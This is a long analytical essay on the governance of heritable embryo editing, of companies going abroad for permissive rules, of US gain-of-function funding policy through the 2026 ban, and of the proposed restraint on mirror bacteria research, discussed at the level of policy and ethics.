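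On 1 June a group led by Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, released a preprint on base editing in embryos. The researchers targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG, which codes for part of the fetal form of haemoglobin. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reports that the group could correct harmful variants of these genes with relatively high efficiency. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer in the Observatory's leadership, told Scientific American that the embryos did not carry a disease-causing mutation to fix. If he is right, the experiment gave useful information about how well the tool works in an embryo but did not show the repair of an inherited disease. Saha added that the experiment "does not establish genome-wide safety or clinical readiness". Egli's group also called clinical use premature.

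The second study, led by University of Cambridge researchers, appeared in Nature on 25 June and had no therapeutic aim. The researchers used base editing to block a gene called NANOG in very early embryos. According to the University of Cambridge, the cells could then no longer form the epiblast, the tissue that develops into the body. The results differed from those in mice, which is a good argument for studying human embryos directly. The researchers cautioned that clinical use would first need rigorous ethical inquiry and oversight, and "broad societal debate and support" (Nature Asia, 2026).

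Safety remains an obstacle. A Columbia-led study published in Nature in September examined how early human embryos repair the damage that editing can do to their DNA. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) stresses that the safety of future treatments depends on this repair and on the limits of the available tools. But researchers can investigate the problem by sequencing edited embryos, counting the unwanted changes and checking whether every cell carries the intended one. A regulator can then set a maximum error rate.

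Scientists disagree about their own part in the other decision. Egli said that researchers like him provide the data, and "there you stop and let others take over". Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell biologist, disputes this in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), arguing that scientists need to be deeply involved in the discussion. He would allow laboratory work like Egli's to continue, but wants at least a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. Egli's modesty is attractive after Asilomar, where scientists kept the policy questions largely to themselves. But nobody has appointed the "others", so a scientist who steps back may leave the decision to whoever is most eager to make it.

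Societal support has no measure comparable to an error rate. The 2015 conditions require agreement but don't specify whose agreement is needed, how much is enough or who decides. Under the 2023 terms, a permissive law might be enough. Supporters of editing could call the large majority on the 2022 British jury a broad consensus. Opponents could answer that the jurors did not represent even the British public, and that people in other countries, such as France, had no say.

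## Embryo-editing companies and the search for permissive countries

Several American start-ups have begun to develop embryo editing without waiting for the societal agreement that the summits called for. Their main legal obstacle at home is the appropriations rider that stops the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos. A company can lobby Congress to drop the rider or, since it doesn't apply abroad, look for a country with looser rules. A New York fertility doctor had already gone abroad with a related technique, which led to a birth in 2016.

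### How the American rider works

Nobody in the United States may test a new drug or biological product on people without an exemption from the FDA, which counts edited embryos among such products. A researcher may normally begin thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. According to Pink Sheet's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*, the rider's 2023 version forbids the FDA to use its funds "to notify a sponsor or otherwise acknowledge receipt of a submission" for research on embryos with an intentional heritable change. The rider's next sentence treats any such application as if it had never arrived, so researchers cannot begin after thirty days just because the agency has not objected.

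The rider does not make embryo editing a crime, so a scientist with private money can still edit embryos in a laboratory if state law allows it. A clinic that started a pregnancy with an edited embryo would break the general rule against testing products without an exemption, and that rule carries penalties. But the United States has no specific offence of implanting an edited embryo, whereas China created one in 2021. An older rider, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, has since 1996 barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, as Charlotte Lozier Institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* explains. American laboratories that edit embryos therefore depend on companies, investors and donors.

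The newer rider began in the House of Representatives, where Robert Aderholt, a Republican from Alabama, proposed the ban. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, describes a first version that also told the FDA to have a committee including religious experts review a report on embryos with three genetic parents. Congress adopted the ban in December 2015. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of the next spending bill. Darnovsky (2019), in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, objected to the removal, arguing that the rider had brought the United States closer to the rules of most other developed countries. The full committee soon restored it by voice vote, according to Advisory Board (2019).

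An elected legislature clearly has the right to make such a rule, but Congress has made this one in a way that is hard to scrutinise. The clause is about a hundred words long in a huge spending bill, and a voice vote leaves no record of who supported it. Still, Benjamin Hurlbut told Undark that the clause has "held a line" and given people time to discuss whether the ban should be permanent. He also thinks this discussion is far from finished.

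Congress must renew the rider every year and has not yet decided whether to include it in the 2027 budget. The House passed H.R. 8646, which would fund the FDA for 2027, in the first week of June 2026, as House Republicans announced in EIN Presswire's *The Republican Recap* (2026). Members approved the terms of debate by 211 to 207, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8646* (2026). The Senate's spending committee released its own bill on 10 November, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Neither bill had become law by the end of November. A stopgap that President Trump signed on 2 September has been funding the FDA and expires on 11 December, as IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports. Stopgaps normally keep the conditions on the previous year's money, so the rider stays in force under them.

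Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thinks another stopgap spending bill is the most likely outcome. The White House wants one that lasts until 31 March. Democrats will control both chambers by then, and Akin (2026), in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, expects that they could revisit policy riders. A Democratic-majority House nearly dropped the embryo-editing rider in 2019, but restored it within weeks. Congress has to renew the ban in every budget negotiation, so it could lapse in a year when few members are paying attention to embryo research.

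### What the companies planned

Preventive, a San Francisco company, has attracted the most attention. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025), reported that the company was working towards the birth of a child from an edited embryo. Its executives had said privately that they knew of an interested couple with a genetic disease. The company had been looking for places that allow embryo editing, and Undark names the United Arab Emirates as one possibility. Its backers include OpenAI head Sam Altman and his husband, as well as Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

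Preventive describes its work more cautiously. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington says it has no present plan to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering a trial, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovenian parenting site Bibaleze. His account is compatible with the Journal's, since a company can be years from a pregnancy and already be looking for somewhere to start one. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the conversations, and Harrington has good reason to sound patient. A published safety study would be better evidence of the company's intentions than either account.

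Bootstrap Bio wanted to make genetic technology "as ubiquitous (and unremarkable) as eyeglasses", and intelligence was a large part of its pitch. Its co-founder Chase Denecke suggested on a podcast that the company might run trials in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras, because its rules for clinical studies are loose. He was talking about gene editing in adults, though some accounts treat this as a plan for edited babies.

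Manhattan Genomics said it was advocating revisions to both riders in US law. The company closed in March 2026, and Cathy Tie, one of its founders, blamed "co-founder conflict". If she is right, neither the law nor a lack of money caused the closure. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States.

Origin is still at an early stage. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie shows a reporter the company's New York laboratory. Its scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations and test whether various gene editors can correct the mutations safely. They also test editors designed with the help of artificial intelligence on other kinds of cells. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift the ban and regulators in other countries to follow. She was personally involved with He Jiankui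 after his release from prison, and says he has no part in the company. If Origin keeps its promise, that will be decent evidence that the rider has effective authority, because Tie disagrees with the rule and has the laboratory and embryos to attempt what it prevents. But she does not yet have a safe method, so her restraint has not really been tested.

One couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, invested in Origin and gave it three embryos. Nicole has familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that fills the gut with growths that can turn cancerous. Surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was thirteen. The couple can use ordinary screening, because on average half of their embryos should be free of the mutation. But several rounds of fertility treatment produced only one healthy embryo, and Nicole miscarried. Demand for editing could therefore extend beyond the very few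 couples who would pass a disease to every embryo.

Helping them would also be hard. Researchers usually inject the editing tool before an embryo is old enough to screen, so they would have to treat the healthy embryos too. They would then have to check whether the edit had worked. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and editing often changes some cells of an embryo and misses others, so the remaining cells may still be faulty even if the sample looks good. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who studied embryo editing at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that a focused company could solve this problem, but it would be "very expensive".

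Money and biology may therefore hold these companies back for longer than the law does. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting of enthusiasts in Berkeley in 2025 that with enough funding someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought that summer that clinical use was three to five years away. The three gene-therapy organisations that want a ten-year moratorium estimate that understanding the risks alone would take much more than a decade. Berry seems to have been estimating how soon someone could try, which is a much lower standard than doing it safely.

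### The New York clinic that went to Mexico

John Zhang, who runs the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, wanted to help a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a disease of the nervous system. The woman carried a mutation that causes the disease in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria have a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from the mother.

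Zhang's team used mitochondrial replacement, often called three-person IVF. They replaced the chromosomes in a donor's egg with those from the woman's egg, then fertilised it with her husband's sperm. The embryo had its parents' chromosomes, but almost all its mitochondria came from the donor. The team made the embryo in New York but transferred it to the woman's womb in Mexico, and she gave birth to a boy in April 2016. He was healthy at seven months, although between 2 and 9 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in the tissues they tested still carried the mutation. His parents declined further routine tests of his mitochondria, which limits what other families can learn from his case.

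The FDA responded in August 2017 with a letter telling Zhang that he could not lawfully perform the procedure in the United States or export the embryo, and that his company must stop advertising it. The agency had already refused to discuss a trial with him, because the rider covers this technique as well as gene editing. It did not fine him. Its argument about exports depended on where he had made the embryo, so a clinic that carried out every step in Mexico would probably have been outside its jurisdiction.

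Despite the letter, Zhang's company stayed in business and became a partner of a clinic in Kyiv that offered the technique to women from abroad. An investigation by the news site STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now offer three-person IVF routinely, according to a summary Emma McDonald Kennedy wrote for the Center for Genetics and Society in November 2026. She adds that clinics have long promoted it for uses beyond mitochondrial disease, without evidence that it works for them. The Center opposes heritable genetic changes, a position STAT does not take. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" will come next.

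In Britain, by contrast, Parliament legalised the same technique in 2015 after public consultations, and a regulator decides on each patient's case. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. British families waited a long time for the treatment, but the programme follows the children's health and publishes the results.

### Research that moved to China

In 2021 a team from China, the United States and Spain reported growing embryos that were part human and part monkey. The researchers put 25 human stem cells into each of 132 macaque embryos and watched them in dishes. By the nineteenth day only three were alive. The long-term aim was to learn how human cells might grow inside another species into organs for transplant.

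The experiments took place in Kunming, in south-western China, although Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, a leading member of the team, worked at the Salk Institute in California. The NIH had stopped funding this kind of research in 2015. A Spanish collaborator told the newspaper El País in 2019 that the team was working in China to avoid legal problems. The Kunming laboratory's expertise was probably another reason. It was among the best in the world at growing monkey embryos, so a scientist would have wanted to work there whatever the rules at home.

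A research ban is in some ways easier to escape than a treatment ban. No patient has to travel, and researchers with partners abroad need not move either. Once the results are published, scientists in the stricter countries can build on them. Those countries therefore benefit from work they would not fund or permit, which makes it harder for them to say they have refused it. But if they object to what the knowledge makes possible, and not just to how the embryos are treated, moving the experiment abroad defeats the purpose of their ban.

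### Whether moving abroad is a proper escape

Some people see nothing wrong with companies moving to permissive countries. Rules can be bad, and the people who suffer under them are often too few to change them. The Ezras, for example, don't have the votes to overrule a congressional committee. People already cross borders for abortions and fertility treatment that their own countries forbid, and many voters who would never do so themselves would be appalled if police met the travellers at the airport. Companies leaving can also lead to better rules. Pink Sheet reports a worry that the United States could lose its lead in the life sciences if firms cannot pursue this research, which may push Congress to examine a clause it has renewed for a decade with little debate.

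This view has some historical support. In the 1970s, Walter Gilbert left Cambridge, Massachusetts, to clone genes at a British laboratory. Nobody came to harm, and the American authorities later relaxed their rules on such work.

But Gilbert moved to a high-security laboratory in a country with its own controls, while Zhang said he had chosen Mexico because it had no rules. A move like Gilbert's replaces one public judgement with another, whereas a move like Zhang's leaves only the researcher's own. So it matters a great deal whether the host country has decided to permit the procedure or has never considered it.

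The survey that the WHO committee used found no country that explicitly permitted heritable editing, and 18 with no relevant rule. A company that went to one of the 18 could not claim that the people there had agreed to its work. Próspera, a special zone in Honduras, would be a worse choice. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional in 2024, so Próspera would be giving permission that, under the court's ruling, it had no right to give.

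Embryo editing also differs from abortion and ordinary fertility treatment in who bears the risk. An adult who goes abroad for an experimental drug takes most of the risk herself. An edited child has not agreed to any risk, and neither have the child's descendants, who will probably live in the country that the parents left. Parents do make serious choices for future children, and a child born with Tay-Sachs disease did not agree to that either. These points support a careful trial with long follow-up, which a clinic chosen for its lack of rules is least likely to provide. Moving to a permissive country is easiest to defend for laboratory work that endangers nobody outside the laboratory, and at present it is hard to defend for starting an edited pregnancy.

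### Remedies that reach across borders

A state can forbid its citizens to do something abroad. Italy made it a crime in 2024 to use a surrogate mother in another country, and New South Wales has had a similar law on commercial surrogacy since 2010. Couples from New South Wales still travel abroad for surrogacy, and prosecutors have hardly ever used the law. The evidence is in a foreign clinic, and punishing the parents would also punish the child. A law aimed at companies and doctors would be easier to enforce and less cruel. The United States already prosecutes American firms that bribe foreign officials, and Congress could forbid American firms to start pregnancies with edited embryos anywhere in the world. The appropriations rider cannot do this, because it controls only how the FDA uses its money. A founder could still move the company abroad before starting, but its American investors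 and doctors would find it harder to move.

Research funders can impose conditions on work wherever it happens. The NIH, for example, penalised Martin Cline for the gene therapy he had attempted in Israel and Italy. The same penalty would not affect a start-up, since the Dickey-Wicker Amendment has already removed federal money from the field. The people who fund Preventive and Origin want the research to succeed. Public funders have some influence over academics who advise such companies and need grants for their other work. They could require these scientists to pledge not to help anyone start an edited pregnancy, but a ban on all contact would deprive the companies of the advisers most likely to slow them down. Amato has said that some people in the field are naive about "what could go wrong".

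At least one patent owner already uses the kind of veto the WHO committee described. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that licenses the original CRISPR and the newer base and prime editing tools, told Undark that its written licences "prohibit any use for human germline modification". Any company that needs those tools is therefore under a private ban, whatever Congress does. Non-profit institutions and government agencies need no written licence for internal research, so the ban leaves academic laboratories free to study embryos. To enforce the ban, the institute would have to find an infringement and sue in a country where it holds a patent. A company could also avoid the ban by designing its own tools. Origin calls its editors "proprietary", and the institute's licence terms will not bind it if those editors fall outside the Broad's patents.

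Journals could have been stricter. A fertility journal published Zhang's report on the Mexican birth, and the leading journal Cell published the monkey experiments. There are good reasons to publish, since other doctors need to know that the boy still carried some of the mutation. But an editor who accepts such work also rewards the researcher for having gone abroad. Editors could ask whether an ethics committee in the researcher's own country would have approved the study, and print the answer. This would have some effect on Preventive, which has promised to publish, but none on a clinic that finds its patients through advertisements.

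Medical boards and professional societies have more power over this work, because an edited embryo is no use without someone to transfer it. A doctor who transfers one abroad usually wants to come home and practise, and a board can take away a licence for conduct in another country. Embryologists and gene-editing scientists often have no comparable licence to lose. Much also depends on whether boards are willing to act, and Zhang kept his New York clinic. A clear rule in advance would help, since boards are understandably reluctant to end a career over something no law specifically mentioned.

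None of these measures affect the host country's doctors, investors or companies. Rumiana Yotova, a specialist in human rights law at the University of Cambridge, therefore wants governments to agree on minimum standards before private companies decide what becomes available and when. Governments that disagree about whether heritable editing is right could still agree on a few rules that supporters and opponents both have reason to want: every edited pregnancy would need a licence from a public regulator and an entry in an open registry before it begins, and the child would have health checks afterwards. A country could still allow editing, but it would have to decide openly and take responsibility for the result.

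Such standards would be easier to negotiate than a worldwide ban, and they would answer the best argument for escaping national rules, because a family could still go to a country that had chosen a different rule. But a government may profit from staying out. A small state with a good fertility clinic could attract rich patients by having no rules, and enough such states could undermine the standards elsewhere. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, thinks there is a point when people know enough about a technology to regulate it sensibly and are still able to, and that heritable editing may reach it soon. Three-person IVF has probably passed that point, since the clinics already have customers, staff and income to defend.

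## Dangerous pathogen research in the United States, from voluntary pause to state ban

The American rider on embryo editing controls how a regulator spends its money. Presidents have acted more directly against dangerous pathogen research, by refusing to fund it. The dispute is about gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters hope these experiments will show which natural viruses might cause a pandemic and help people prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. Flu researchers halted such work themselves in 2012, and by 2026 the White House had forbidden federal agencies to fund it.

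### The bird-flu pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The NIH had helped pay for both experiments.

The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the panel advised the journals Science and Nature to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it supported publication, and both papers appeared in full that year. The panel had no power over the journals, and the experiments were already finished when it gave its advice.

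In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in their research and later extended it to about a year. The group included the researchers most able to continue, so the pause is decent evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, although its leaders had already done the experiments that mattered most to them.

The scientists had decided for themselves when to pause their research, but they accepted that the US government, as their funder, would decide how they could resume it. When they ended the pause in January 2013, they told colleagues in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, to wait until the government had set its terms. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two new policies the next month.

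### Funding pauses and reviews from 2014 to 2024

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful or easier to spread. It asked researchers with existing grants or private funding to stop voluntarily.

The NIH had to decide which projects the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how, in mid-2016, an informal committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The committee discussed whether the proposal needed stricter scrutiny, then let it through without checking further. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, and its reading of the emails is not neutral. But whatever the emails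 show, the arrangement was poor, because an agency that funds research was deciding whether a ban on funding applied to that research.

The pause ended in December 2017, and proposals to make viruses more dangerous then went through an extra review before the final funding decision (The Verge Today, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). The reviewers worked for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, and saw only the proposals that its agencies sent them. Outsiders could see very little of this process. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, was still urging HHS to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks (GAO, *High Risk Research*, 2026).

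In May 2024 the White House science office announced a broader system for reviewing risky pathogen studies. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new policy pleased people who usually disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, gave it an A minus in a New York Times article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but complained about secrecy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University who worries about impeding useful virus research, was also largely positive. Approval from both sides was a good sign, as it had been in Cambridge in 1977, but the policy was never tried.

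### The president's order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the office took more than fourteen months.

In June the NIH told its grant holders to review their projects. According to the notice, which the University of Maine quotes, the NIH would terminate support for foreign groups in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend other funding for such research at least until the new policy was in place. Some newspapers reported instead that it was ending all of this funding. The NIH applied these rules even to collaborations that received no NIH money. Grant holders had until the end of the month to reply, according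 to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

The order was a moratorium because it had a condition for ending, but only the government could meet that condition, and researchers could do nothing to hasten it. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

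### What the 2026 policy forbids

The science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and the government published it on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which according to a footnote includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of normal biological molecules)
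- weakening people's or animals' immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or eradicated

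The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss of agricultural trade. Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, but this one covers any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, and some that damage equipment.

The drafters declare that such research should not happen "in any circumstance". But in another footnote they tell readers to weigh the possible benefit to medicines and vaccines against the harm. If that benefit counts when deciding whether a project is dangerous, the ban is less absolute than it looks, and researchers cannot know what it permits until someone rules on a real case.

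### Who classifies a project and who reviews it

Between forbidden and ordinary research is a class of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund after a review. A proposal goes through several hands:

1. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, decides whether the project falls into either class and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, she and a committee at her institution analyse its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but does not require it, as Cambridge did.
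3. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
4. The funding agency checks the classification. If it wants to fund a doubtful project, it sends the project to a single review body for the whole government, with a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
5. The review body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, and the agency decides. In a declared emergency, or when national security is at stake, the review can take 30 days or less.

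Each year, the review body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have classified as harmless. If ongoing work might meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply even to someone who failed to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous. An individual's violation may also count against their employer. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* warns of liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, because institutions must certify compliance to be paid.

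The policy is not yet fully in operation. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue instructions, a deadline that passed on 17 November 2026, while another gives them 180 days. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal rules for researchers, still listed no NIH instructions. The projects suspended in 2025 therefore remain suspended.

### Private money, foreign laboratories and computers

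The policy does not ban privately funded research. According to a footnote, stopping all such work in the United States would need "additional statutory action", and the law firm Jones Day (2026) pointed out the same gap in November. A privately funded scientist's obligations depend on where she works.

| Source of money | Where the work happens | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Anywhere | No dangerous gain-of-function research; review of doubtful projects |
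| Private | An institution that also receives federal money for life sciences | The institution must assess the project and report dangerous or doubtful work to its main federal funder every year |
| Private | An institution with no federal money | Nothing, though the government encourages similar oversight and may hold a refusal against later applicants |

A university with hundreds of federal grants will probably not risk them for one privately funded experiment, so the policy is likely to deter some research that it doesn't forbid. A company that sells to private customers and never applies for grants has much less to lose. Separate regulations on listed pathogens and toxins still apply to it, but they don't ban gain-of-function research.

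Congress could close the gap, but the main proposals would not. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists bills that would subject federally funded gain-of-function research to independent review or ban it. One of them, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. The board would have a firmer legal basis than a presidential policy, but it too would control only public money.

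Federal money reaches foreign laboratories. Under the new policy, agencies may not fund life sciences research in a country of concern, or work abroad by institutions or people of concern, however harmless the project. Officials have to draw up the list, and if China is on it, the policy would now rule out a grant to an institute in Wuhan. For research elsewhere that could pose a threat, the agency must check that the laboratory's oversight meets American standards. These rules rest on the power that funders generally have over their grant holders' work abroad.

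Purely computational research, including models and software and even their use to design new forms of biological agents, remains eligible for federal money unless it involves a listed country, institution or person. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have a group of officials monitor the use of artificial intelligence in biology rather than cut off funding for it.

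A sensible reason for limiting this policy to laboratory work is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. A ban on biological modelling would also stop much useful work. But a federally funded scientist could publish a design that no agency would pay her to build, and a private laboratory could then build it without breaking the policy. The drafters clearly know that information can be dangerous, because they count an "information hazard" among the harmful consequences that make an experiment forbidden.

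### The right to withhold money

The flu researchers of 2012 bound themselves by a promise, and the journals could ignore the biosecurity panel's expert advice. Every later decision depended on the government's control of its grants. A government surely has the right to decide what it pays for. A scientist who signs a grant agreement is also in much the same position as Buchanan and Keohane's club member, who agreed to the rules in advance.

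That argument is weaker for scientists who have no other source of funding. The federal government pays for so much American academic research on pathogens that losing its support usually ends a project, and a scientist who must accept its conditions or leave the field has hardly agreed to them. The suspensions of 2025 also covered projects that agencies had already approved under earlier rules. Those scientists had accepted that the government might change the terms, but they had no say in the change.

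The president can reply that voters elected him, not the biosecurity panel. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, made a similar claim in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), where he presented the policy as part of a pledge he made to the American public at his confirmation hearing. Congress also had some part in the policy, since a 2023 spending act requires the executive to review its rules on this research regularly. But Congress has not voted on the ban itself, so the next president can remove it as easily as Trump removed the 2024 policy. Scientists who need ten years to build a research programme have reason to want a more durable rule, whether it allows the research or bans it.

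In a newspaper article that the virologist Wain-Hobson quotes, Bhattacharya praised Enrico Fermi, who, before starting the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, calculated that it could not blow up Chicago. Bhattacharya wrote that federally funded researchers would now take the same care. Fermi's care may have been admirable, but he judged the safety of his own experiment in the middle of a city that knew nothing about it. The comparison therefore fits a different view of authority, in which scientists decide for themselves whether their research is safe.

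### Vague rules and lost research

Many microbiologists object that they cannot tell what the policy forbids. The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight but thinks shutting down such broadly defined research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Lipsitch, who wants tighter rules, thinks agencies could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

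Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned against this research for years, calls the complaint nonsense. He points out that most of the seven categories come from the 2004 Fink report, so microbiologists have had two decades to get used to them. This only partly answers the complaint, because the Fink report proposed its categories to pick out experiments for review, and a description broad enough for that purpose may be far too broad for a ban.

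The policy's wording supports the microbiologists here. It forbids research that has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but only requires review if experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Two honest scientists could easily classify the same experiment differently, and one could lose her funding for it. The definitions also describe the risk plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" potentially dangerous research, although agencies may fund such research if the scientist follows the plan. Good instructions from the agencies could fix much of this.

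The suspended projects are the best evidence that useful work is being lost. Some involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. According to 虎嗅网, agencies also halted some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government's own summary, says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research, and the policy permits developing essential medical products. The new review may allow some projects to resume, but a tuberculosis researcher who has been waiting since 2025 has lost more than a year.

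Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better laboratories would reduce accidents but would not prevent the misuse of published results, which critics of the bird-flu experiments also feared.

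Some scientists suspect a political motive. The administration wrote the policy after years of argument, still unresolved, over whether the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory or from animals. Gronvall thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill" on infectious disease research of all kinds. She does not oppose all regulation, since she views the 2024 policy favourably. Wain-Hobson replies that the NIH has no reason to want this, since it pays for the research. He is probably right that the agency does not want to damage its own field, but vague rules with severe penalties can frighten researchers even if nobody intended them to.

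### Whether scientists should review each other

Critics of the research have a different complaint, that its reviewers have too much in common with the researchers. Reviewers often come from the same field and may need grants from the same agency. Wain-Hobson accuses universities of approving risky proposals to collect overheads, the part of a grant that pays an institution's running costs. He also accuses ASM of defending privilege, and thinks microbiologists brought the government's intervention on themselves by refusing to deal with the problem. Dworkin made a milder version of this charge at Asilomar.

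The usual reply is that outsiders do not understand the experiments well enough to judge them. Wain-Hobson partly agrees, since he welcomes the duty on principal investigators to classify their own work because they know the science best. But they also have the most to lose from classifying it honestly. The audits and penalties give them a reason to be careful, but also a reason to avoid anything doubtful, including work that a good reviewer would have allowed.

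The review body is an improvement on the NIH's informal committee of 2016, since it stands outside any single agency and its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The government calls it an "independent third-party" body, but that overstates its independence, because the agencies that fund the research will set it up and government officials will sit on it. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a separate authority for the whole field. Either body could be partisan, depending on how its members are chosen, and a virologist who distrusts the president will want to know who chose the review body's members before she accepts its rulings.

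## Mirror bacteria, a ban proposed before the thing exists

The American policy of July 2026 denies federal money to anyone trying to create a mirror organism, which nobody yet knows how to make. Scientists had asked for a ban about a year and a half earlier, and some of them had been working towards such an organism themselves.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms, which mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a 2024 paper in Science, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned against making one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or fight a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, but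 it could grow because some common nutrients have no handedness. The researchers could not rule out a bacterium that spread through many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away.

### The researchers who gave it up

Most of the 38 doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life. Some of the group had received a multimillion-dollar grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to build mirror cells. Public funders in China and Europe had supported related work, as Ireland recounts in *Danger in the mirror* (2026).

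Adamala explains her change of mind in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a pair of 2025 letters in Issues in Science and Technology. She had worked on making long mirror molecules and was not equipped to judge what a mirror cell might do to ecosystems or human health. She joined the early discussions of the danger only because she also worked on biosafety. She thinks scientists regulated themselves successfully here, but were lucky. She is probably right about the luck, since scientists had published a warning about mirror organisms in Science in 1992, and a major funder was still paying for such work in 2019.

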